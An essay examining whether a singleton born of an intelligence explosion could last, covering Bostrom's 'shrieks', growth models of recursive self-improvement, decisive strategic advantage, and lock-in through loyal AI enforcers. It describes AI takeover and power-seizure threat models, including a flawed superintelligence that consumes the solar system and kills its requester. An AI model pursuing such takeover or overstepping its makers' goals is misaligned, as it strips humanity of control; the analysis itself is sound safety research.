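# Would a Singleton Born of an Intelligence Explosion Be Permanent, and Does It Matter Who or What Starts It?

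## What a singleton is, and the three claims in question

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and applied it to humanity's long-run future. A world government would be the most familiar example, but the concept is much wider. Singletons are of interest partly because of the idea that one could form suddenly, if machines or enhanced minds began to improve themselves at an accelerating pace and the leader pulled away from everyone else. Such a singleton might last forever. A great deal would then depend on who started the process and what they wanted, and perhaps also on whether the self-improving mind began as a computer program or as a copy of a person's brain.

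### Two powers, many forms

Bostrom defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Size matters less than the absence of rivals. Several singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect each other, but a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within its reach. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adopts this definition from Bostrom's note, written two decades earlier.

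A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could meet the definition. So could a superintelligent machine, provided no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also allows for singletons with no ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold the same fundamental values, those cultures and their values together would count as an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code might also spread because its followers enforce it. Suppose the code requires followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can easily check on one another, joining benefits even someone who cares nothing for the code, and eventually everyone joins. If the code is also prescriptive enough to coordinate action across world society, the result is a singleton.

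A singleton also doesn't have to be monolithic. It could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants could set its policy through elected representatives. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as basic security. At the other extreme, as LessWrong's *Singleton* entry notes, a singleton need not support a civilization at all, and might obliterate the existing one on coming to power. The term therefore doesn't imply that a singleton would be good or bad.

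### Explosions and emulations

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) first described a mechanism that could quickly produce a singleton, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. A machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This runaway process is called an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) writes that its most crucial assumption is that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

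The mind at the start of the process could be an emulation, also called an upload or "em", rather than a machine in Good's sense. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal workings that cause them. Because brains are noisy, an emulation would not have to match the original act for act, but only stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

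The makers of an emulation would not have to understand as much as the makers of an AI built from scratch. On Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis, they would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but would not need to know why the arrangement produces thought. *Feasibility of whole brain emulation* (Sandberg, 2013) describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

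An emulation also starts with the goals of the person who was scanned, whereas somebody has to program or train goals into an AI and may get them wrong. Chalmers expects such "human-based" systems to share the basic values of their human sources, including their faults, and he thinks the risks may be smaller because people know those faults well.

He also sees a limitation in brain emulation. Developers can make a machine-learning AI smarter by improving the learning method, but past a certain point, copying a brain more accurately yields only a more accurate copy. An emulation therefore needs further enhancement to start an intelligence explosion, and that enhancement makes it less like the human whose familiarity made it seem safe.

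### Three ways to end up with a narrow future

Bostrom (2002) combined these ideas in *Existential Risks*. The paper classifies disasters that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One class, which he calls "shrieks", consists of futures in which people or their successors reach a far more capable "posthuman" condition, but one that covers only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. He lists three shrieks, plus a catch-all for the unforeseen.

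One is takeover by a "transcending upload", an emulation enhanced until it is superintelligent. This could happen if emulation arrives before human-level AI. An upload's intelligence is comparatively easy to enhance by running it faster, giving it more computing resources or streamlining its architecture. Past some point the upload can devise further improvements itself, and each smarter version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays at a roughly human level. It could then invent new technologies rapidly, and might well be able to stop anyone else from uploading if it wanted to. The resulting world might reflect "one particular egoistical upload's preferences".

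Another is flawed superintelligence, in which a machine takes over and pursues goals that its makers gave it by mistake. In an example Bostrom uses for a related extinction scenario, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

The remaining case is a repressive global regime, in which an intolerant world government forms, perhaps out of mistaken religious or ethical convictions, proves stable, and permits only a small part of the good things a posthuman world could contain. A small group could bring this about if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals, because the machine would do exactly what the group asked.

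Human motives drive both the upload case, where the superintelligence has a person's own desires, and the regime case, where it serves the desires of its owners. The flawed machine is different because its makers may have wished everyone well but failed at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A perfect method of alignment would remove that danger but would not prevent a repressive regime, and if anything it would give the regime's founders a more dependable tool.

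Bostrom thought the three cases had "substantial probability", and he ranked his scenarios in rough order of likelihood, with the transcending upload first among the shrieks. This was one philosopher's judgement, and he offered such rankings mainly as a basis for discussion. AI has since advanced much further than brain emulation, so uploads seem less likely to come first than they did in 2002. The regime case now looks stronger by comparison. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the extreme possibility that a single person could have access to millions of superintelligent AI systems, all helping that person to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that authoritarian countries able to reinvest more of their output might expand their industry faster, which could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. The launcher, meaning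 whoever starts an explosion and sets its initial aims, might therefore be anything from one individual to a government, and the term includes an emulated person who undergoes the explosion.

### Why anyone would want a singleton

All three cases end badly, but Bostrom does not think singletons are bad in themselves. On his account, the ability to solve global coordination problems is what all possible singletons have in common. Some of these problems may be impossible to solve while many independent powers share the top level.

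Arms races are the clearest example, since they are costly even when no war follows. A race to colonize space could be another. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, competitors without a singleton burn up the resources they are competing for. Undirected evolution could also lead to a dreadful outcome, because competition rewards whatever reproduces and expands, whether or not people value it. A singleton could change what competition rewards. Finally, Bostrom argues that a singleton might prevent extreme inequality if it were set up by agreement before any state or individual gained an overwhelming technological lead, because it could then share out the gains more fairly. A state or individual that already had such a lead might instead form a singleton by taking everything.

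But a singleton would also leave everyone dependent on one decision-making agency. When a state goes bad today, the rest of the world limits the damage. Competitors overtake it or neighbours intervene, some of its people leave, foreign technology filters in, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers or revolutionaries. A bad singleton would face none of these corrections, because there would be no other societies outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself as insurance, but a bad one would have little reason to do so. He also lists two lesser drawbacks, extra layers of bureaucracy and the violence that could follow if one nation tried to impose a singleton on others strong enough to resist.

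His "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not, chiefly because social organization has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. Extrapolating from this trend gives weak support, since the final step would remove all competitors, which no earlier step did. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection would help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder one that depended on central control.

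### What humanity could lose

The claim that an intelligence explosion would "disenfranchise humanity" can mean at least four things, and one of them might happen without the others.

The worst outcome is extinction, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines as the disappearance of every living human. The paper distinguishes this from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic means of regaining it. Disempowered people might still be alive and even prosperous.

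People could also lose their property but keep their lives, and even a vote, while the world's resources passed to someone else. Bostrom's 2002 paper, in a passage on competition among posthuman types, distinguishes between a group whose share of total resources dwindles while its holdings stay intact and a group whose holdings shrink until it dies out. Nearly perfect property rights would protect a group's holdings but not its share.

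Disenfranchisement usually means something close to the loss of political voice, but usage varies. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales says that humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over civilization's shape, and he counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence. By that standard, the repressive regime disenfranchises nobody, even if it silences billions. Whether a transcending upload disenfranchises humanity would depend on whether the upload counts as human, though the people it shut out would have lost their say either way. Bales recognizes that some humans might use AI to disempower the rest, but sets this possibility aside because his subject is takeover by AI systems. This report is about who or what starts the intelligence explosion, so its definition has to cover that possibility. Here, disenfranchisement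 means that most of humanity loses any effective say over the future, whether or not they also lose property or life.

The central harm in the shrieks is rule by one narrow set of values, which can occur with or without a loss of political voice. If everyone converged on a single narrow moral code, the future would be narrow even though nobody had lost a vote. A friendly machine might also leave room for many ways of life without consulting anyone.

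Humans could avoid several of these losses through what Chalmers calls integration, in which they become superintelligent themselves by enhancement or emulation. He prefers this to living in isolation or as inferiors. An upload that prevented everyone else from uploading would close off much of this option.

### How the three claims hang together

The debate about launchers comes down to three claims:

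1. *Permanence.* A rapid intelligence explosion could produce a singleton that never ends.
2. *Motives.* The identity and motives of whoever launched it would then settle the future.
3. *Origin.* Starting from an emulated human brain instead of an AI changes the risk that most of humanity loses its say.

The claim about motives depends on permanence. If the singleton fell after two hundred years, its launcher's character would matter enormously to the people who lived under it, but perhaps not much to anyone a million years later. Permanence is not enough, however, because it requires only that the institution survive. A world republic could last forever and change its goals at every election, until its founders' wishes no longer had any influence. A flawed superintelligence could last forever while pursuing aims that nobody ever held. For the launcher's motives to decide the future, they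 have to get into the singleton intact and then resist value drift, the gradual and unintended change of aims over time. They also have to be locked in, so that no one inside or outside the singleton can alter them.

The definition of a singleton can make the permanence claim seem trivially true, because it includes the power to prevent any threat. A world order that eventually collapses can then look as though it never was a singleton. Bostrom avoids this problem by treating perpetual stability as a further possibility that depends on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies. A singleton might also choose to dissolve itself, even if it could defeat every threat.

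The claim about origin depends partly on the claim about motives, since it hardly matters whose brain was scanned if the launcher's aims get lost along the way. Emulation makes the launcher and the superintelligence the same mind, so nobody has to translate human wishes into a machine's goals, but it is uncertain whether a person's values would survive enhancement. Chalmers warns that values may not last all the way to superintelligence, whether the starting point is human or not, because a crisis could force a system to create a powerful successor in a hurry, and any enhancement may have unforeseen effects. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) accordingly treats the choice of the first upload as a safety decision. It recommends someone versed in AI research, of suitable age, and without brain trauma or mental disorder, though these qualities are easier to test for than what a person would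 do with unrivalled power.

Yet the origin claim could be true even if the other two were false. Emulation might make a sudden breakaway more or less likely, or it might fill the world with competing copies. Either would change most people's prospects, whether or not a lasting singleton formed.

An intelligence explosion produces a singleton, permanent or not, only if the leader gains a "decisive strategic advantage" before anyone else catches up. This means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

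## Growth models: could the first to start an explosion outgrow everyone else?

Once improved minds are designing better ones, a leader who speeds up while everyone else stands still might need only a few months' head start to outgrow them. If rivals speed up too, or copy what the leader finds, the same head start may make little difference. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this in a long series of blog posts, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The exchange was later published as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" was their word for very fast self-improvement). Part of it concerned emulations, the kind of machine intelligence Hanson felt he understood best.

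### Shulman's model

Shulman begins at the point when a project can copy one of its own engineers as an emulation and run it for less than it would cost to hire another engineer. The project can also run an emulation at high speed while it studies an unfamiliar field, then make many copies of it. Computing hardware replaces expert people as the scarce input.

He describes such a project with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulation's design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency level, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Since *h* times *e* is the number of researchers at work, knowledge accumulates at the rate

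*ds/dt = h · e(s)*

Shulman treats *h* as fixed in the short run, so the outcome depends entirely on how quickly *e* rises with *s*. He left that function open, remarking only that steady doubling would require a very specific one, and that if *e* rose much less, self-improvement would "slow to a crawl". The simplest family of functions that shows why is *e = s^a*, in which each doubling of knowledge brings *a* doublings of efficiency.

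When *a* = 1/2, the solution is √s = √s₀ + ht/2, where s₀ is the initial knowledge. Efficiency then rises at a constant rate. Progress never stops, but each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

With *a* = 1, knowledge grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/*h* units of time for as long as the equation holds.

With *a* = 2, the solution is 1/s = 1/s₀ − ht, and knowledge becomes infinite at time 1/(h·s₀). Nothing real becomes infinite, so the result means that growth outpaces any exponential until something the equation leaves out constrains it, such as a physical limit on what the hardware can compute.

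Multiplying *h* by ten makes the same history happen ten times faster in all three cases, but it doesn't change the shape of the curve. Shulman concluded that diminishing returns may cancel out the gains on a small hardware base, while a large one causes an explosion. With this family of functions, that is a claim about speed, which still matters a good deal. If a government gave a project much of the nation's server capacity, the project could run many millions of copies, where a few thousand employees had built the first one. Even a project in the slow regime might get through decades of research in a year. The model assumes that a million researchers accomplish a million times as much as one, which is generous, and later models discount for it.

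### What a six-month lead turns into

Suppose two projects follow the same curve on equal hardware, six months apart, and the follower learns nothing from the leader. The leader's efficiency, as a multiple of the follower's, would be as follows.

| Growth | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| *a* = 1/2, from a negligible start | 2 times after one year, 1.05 times after ten |
| *a* = 1, doubling every three months | 4 times, permanently |
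| *a* = 1, doubling every two weeks | about 8,000 times, permanently |
| *a* = 2 | 49 times a month before the leader's curve goes to infinity, about 730 times a week before, and no upper limit |

In the exponential rows, the leader's 8,000-fold advantage comes from the thirteen doublings that fit into its 26-week lead. That ratio then stays constant, and the follower always reaches the leader's present position half a year later. The advantage is decisive only if the leader can do something within those six months that the follower can't later undo.

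Unequal hardware changes this, because in the exponential regime the growth rate is proportional to *h*. A project with twice the hardware doubles twice as often, so its lead widens without limit even though neither project grows faster than exponentially. A large enough advantage in computer chips could therefore let one project outgrow the others, as most writers expect an explosion to do.

### Leaks, loans and trade

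Hanson objected mainly to the assumption that the follower learns nothing. In his debate scenario, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways of doing it, so he expected rivals to copy the first success quickly, leaving the leader about a year ahead at most. He also expected early efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude, with later gains hard to find. In the model, this means *a* soon drops. He thought the leader would become fantastically rich, and a leading nation might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but neither would take over.

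His reading of history supports this up to a point. He argued that humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could hardly copy human innovations. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so their leads were far smaller. He also offered as a test case Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributes this to the thousands of small insights that most tools need, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the team's feedback loop was too weak because better tools never made Engelbart smarter. We can't tell from one failed case which of them is right.

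Shulman answered that a project might not leak if it scanned a few loyal experts and staffed itself with their copies. He noted that Google and the hedge fund Renaissance had kept technical secrets for months or more, and that armed forces had kept them far longer when the people involved believed in the cause. Hanson replied that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, but neither he nor Shulman had any evidence about how a million copies of one person would get along.

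Hanson's second objection was about opportunity cost. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and would rent for $100. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up $100 of income, so its research costs as much as a customer's would. Yudkowsky objected that the leader gets its researchers wholesale while others pay retail. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would merge into vast conglomerates, and conglomerates usually do worse than their parts. This is sound economics for a product on the market, but Shulman replied that the project need not put its product on the market. While only one project knows the design, nobody else can buy such research at any price. Selling the technology would also give away the secret and bring the price down, so a patient profit-seeker might hold it back and improve it first.

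Miller then pointed out that a follower can borrow whatever it needs if investors expect it to make a profit in the long run, so the leader's income gives the leader no financial edge. Shulman accepted this where property rights are secure, but doubted that lenders could count on repayment from a debtor that had just gone through an intelligence explosion and could ignore the courts. A loan raises the follower's *h*, but it can't supply the researcher-years the leader has already put in unless someone sells or steals the results.

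These arguments rested on a disagreement about war. Hanson complained that the others assumed everyone would behave as if in a total war. He said that wars are rare and getting rarer, and that people would adopt cheap emulations because they are profitable, like any other lower-cost technology. Miller replied that wars are rare because they are seldom profitable now, and that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon more than a third of the men die from warfare. Shulman pointed out that a strong group usually spares a weak one partly because it can trade with it or tax it, an incentive that would disappear if the weak group's labour became worth less than its upkeep.

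He also thought governments would nationalise the technology before Hanson's firms could compete, because no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave it in private hands. Miller pictured the two countries' armed forces in a prisoner's dilemma, each better off racing whatever the other did. If they were right, a company might build the first self-improving mind, but a state would launch it and set its aims.

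### Bottlenecks

Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, raises a different objection to the model. To pursue a goal, an agent has to predict how the world will respond to its actions, and the quality of its predictions depends on its algorithm, computing power and data. Rewriting itself improves only the algorithm. Even the best algorithm can extract only so much from a given body of data, and new data and hardware have to come from the outside world, at whatever pace it allows. If he is right, *e(s)* flattens, and self-modification alone does not produce an explosion.

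This is convincing for an isolated mind, but less so for a project that can buy computers, run experiments and hire people, which is the kind Shulman had in mind. It also leaves open how far above human level the flattening would begin. A limit that took effect only after a millionfold improvement would not be reassuring.

Bottlenecks inside the research process are easier to observe. Thomas Kwa, who works at the AI evaluator METR, argues in a post on AI-assisted research at Anthropic that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, it limits total output however fast coding becomes. If non-coding work takes up half of everyone's time, even instant coding can only double output. The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions for which its philosophical defenders have given too little support.

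### Models of a software explosion

Researchers have since tried to measure the quantity Shulman left open, but for AI rather than emulations. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI that can do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which is the same quantity as the exponent *a*.

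They illustrate it with a toy model in which all progress consists of papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last, so infinitely many fit into eight months.

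Researchers can estimate *r* before anyone automates the work, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It got 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raise their guess to between 1 and 4 to include improvements that such figures leave out. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past discoveries may have depended on ever larger computers and their scenario holds computers constant. That range falls on both sides of the dividing line, and they put the probability of an explosion at between 30% and 60% if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

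They also find that a fizzle can still be fast. If software doubles in the first month and *r* is 0.7, it improves about thirtyfold within the year, roughly the recent pace of AI progress from all sources. Training each new system takes months, but they find that this would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because better software can shorten the training. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes nine-tenths as long as the last, any number of runs fit into 20 months.

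Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how far such a process would get. Their model starts with AI that replaces every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the previous one, where *p* measures how much adding researchers who work in parallel speeds up progress. At the median value of *p*, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%. They also let *r* fall to zero as software nears its limits.

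| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel work, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Drawing values at random from these ranges, they find a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. If the progress has to happen in four months, the probabilities fall to about 40% and 10%. Barring a change of paradigm, they expect a serious acceleration but not a thirtyfold one.

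Davidson and Houlden reach their median *r* of 1.2 through a series of adjustments. They start with Epoch's 1.4 and double it because better training also yields more capable models. They then raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that come with each increase in hardware scale. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. Halving any one of the multipliers would put the result below 1, too low for an explosion. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this and put little faith in the specific numbers.

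The feedback loop also contributes less than the word "explosion" suggests. With every parameter at its median, software at first doubles about every 11 days. It speeds up by a few per cent per doubling, then begins to slow down after about seven doublings. Most of the acceleration comes from an eightfold jump in pace at the start, when a huge artificial workforce arrives at once. Six months in, the leader's software would have doubled about 17 times, putting it more than 100,000-fold ahead of a rival just starting. But 17 doublings amount to only about two years of ordinary AI progress at the recent rate, since Davidson and Houlden estimate that software has been doubling every three months and accounts for half of all AI progress. A gap of that size would matter enormously in a contest between AI systems. The model can't show whether it would let one side conquer the other, because it doesn't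 include factories or armies.

### The measured pace

By late 2026, some measurements could be compared with these growth models. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. As of November, this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At that pace, a six-month lag is a gap of a little over threefold, close to the mildest exponential case. But companies were also buying far more hardware during this period, so the trend by itself doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR also warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

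Google DeepMind's own accounts of that feedback seem to conflict. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Then, in an interview that The News International covered at the end of November, the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to maintain the same speed, which is what it would see if *r* were near or below 1.

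Outsiders can't easily check how much AI is speeding up a lab's research. When Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed little risk from automated research, METR (2026) found the case inadequately supported. It relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey, and earlier work had shown that people judge such speed-ups badly. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance of a substantial acceleration before AI automates research completely. Simulations that start from complete automation leave out this earlier acceleration too, though Davidson and Houlden also ran a version with a gradual build-up and got much the same result.

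The public rankings show little sign of any company breaking away from the others. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on October 28, 2026. By November 17, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. On Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, Fable 5.2 beat the previous record, held by an OpenAI model, by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. OpenAI roughly matched it about a week later. These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gaps could be wider or narrower.

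The best models whose weights anyone can download come from Chinese companies and trail the leaders by some months. The difference in hardware may matter more than this lag. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's at Horinger, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. That figure compares two sites, not two countries, but if growth depends on hardware as in Shulman's equation, a similar difference at the national level would turn a lag of months into a widening gap.

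### Could one country outgrow the world?

To become dominant, a power needs a strong economy as well as better software. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from the research organisation that published both software models, examines whether the leader could pull away peacefully, just by growing. If all economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader wouldn't pull away, because the ratios between them would stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more of them, which produces more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets larger. Forethought uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), which is Shulman's model with *a* = 2, applied to national income. In this model, whoever starts larger grows faster and eventually produces nearly everything. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate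 growth that much.

The first problem with the argument is trade. Economies that trade freely grow as a unit, so if a country with 25% of world output tried to grow alone, the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take America's from a quarter to about 70%. No country can make everything it needs, especially advanced chips, and suddenly cutting off trade might reduce output to a third of its previous level for a while. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, output would soon recover, and the leader could threaten to cut off trade to negotiate favourable terms.

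Forethought finds Hanson's objection that technology spreads the most serious. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by adopting what others had invented. A buyer can take a robot apart, and users can train a rival AI on the answers of one they rent. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies competing to profit from their AI would help foreigners build the new machines abroad. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought thinks an alliance might do so by extending today's export controls on chips, or a small group might do so after seizing power with the help of obedient AI.

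A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disputes that blocking the spread would take so much effort, because leaking and spying happen at human speed. If the leader is advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, a secret that takes six months to leak is already out of date by 50 years of normal progress. This argument works well for blueprints and know-how that people have to absorb, but badly for the AI itself, which is a file. A thief who copies it catches up with the leader at once, and after that the difference in hardware determines who grows faster.

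An alliance that outgrew everyone else wouldn't yet be a singleton, because part of it could still outgrow the rest. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to start the process. They might also trust a shared ideology or binding promises to hold them together, and within a single country the government could forbid a breakaway.

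A single company would find this harder, because it would need to own most of the world's machines as well as its best minds. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. To match that, a company that began with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival caught up would have to double its capital every month. Forethought first estimated a doubling time of about a year, but later judged the company's chances better if a software explosion had already happened.

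Growth also ends once the leader reaches the limits of technology. The others then catch up, and the leader would stay ahead only if it had already taken something that nobody could copy. Forethought suggests the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output when it expanded into space could claim 90% or more of the solar system and keep that share after losing its technical advantage.

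### From a lead to domination

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) judges whether a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage by comparing the lag between competing projects with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. He expected the lag to be between a few months and a few years. If the transition to superintelligence takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish it before the second begins. If it takes many years, several projects will go through it at the same time. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, a few years of progress in one year, falls between these cases, where it could go either way.

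Members of an online reading group on the book discussed the claim under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. They considered the estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The researcher Paul Christiano noted that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Another participant thought the team needn't match the whole economy, since it would only need to overpower the armies, or could steal. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate the assets of a company that had become so productive. He took more seriously the possibility of a sudden change in what is valuable. If research ability went from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a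 company with 0.01% of the resources could suddenly have 90%, provided nobody had anticipated the change. Grace added that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

So much of the argument depends on surprise and on the leader's willingness to act. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes what a willing leader could do after an explosion, such as stopping other projects by sabotage, persuasion or force, or seizing space and keeping others out. The first project might instead hand power back, for instance to elected leaders, but Forethought stresses that this would be the project's own choice. How likely anyone is to have that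 choice depends on how fast, how large and how concentrated in one place the explosion is.

Rivals may try to stop the leader before it outgrows them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang claim that a state seeking AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. If every great power knows that the others can wreck its project, none can dominate and the world stays multipolar.

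This is most believable for a slow build-up around large, visible data centres. A software explosion is harder to deter because it needs no new buildings. Eth and Davidson warn that outsiders would find software progress hard to observe and that rules based on counting chips would soon be out of date. If software became twice as good every 11 days, it would be around forty times as good by the time a rival had taken two months to notice and decide what to do. In 2008, Shulman assumed that a nuclear-armed leader would be safe from attack during those weeks, since an attack would mean nuclear war. Cyberattacks may avoid that risk, if a state will accept a ruined training run without retaliating. Sabotage only delays an explosion, though, because the damaged project can rebuild or another can take the lead, and rivals have to succeed again each time. Shulman preferred treaties backed by inspection,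 and thought that without them the world would have to trust the motives of whoever was ahead.

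## Analyses of durability: what could make a singleton last, and what could end it

Winning a decisive lead doesn't guarantee keeping it. Every past empire has fallen or shrunk, so anyone who thinks a singleton could last for millions of years has to explain what would be different. The most detailed explanation is in *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), which argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, would let people build institutions that faithfully pursue chosen values for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years".

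Their paper, which Forethought republished as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), is about what someone could build, with little on what anyone is likely to build. It relies on engineering arguments because nobody can run the experiment. Holden Karnofsky used the same idea in his essays on the "most important century". In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he listed it among the weakest points of his case and called his own treatment "pretty hand-wavy".

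### How regimes end

Dictators who lose power against their will mostly lose it to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who left office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratize forced out 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

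AI could shorten that list by replacing the insiders. If machines commanded the army, ran the ministries and kept the power stations going, and all pursued the regime's goals, nobody could stage a coup. That would protect the ruler, but not necessarily the regime's original programme. Finnveden and colleagues point out that coups sometimes stop a leader from changing a regime's course. Machines that obeyed the ruler's latest orders would remove that check. If they obeyed a founding document instead, they might overrule the ruler.

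An army of loyal machines would take away one of a revolt's best chances, which is that soldiers stop obeying. When protests spread across Romania in December 1989, the army refused to go on using force against the crowds, and within three days Nicolae Ceauşescu was under arrest. Machines could also watch everybody. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly the computing power of a human brain, so one AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, or some seven times world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would fall below 1% of that output. They doubt that a dominant institution would need this much surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or leaving for uninhabited parts of space.

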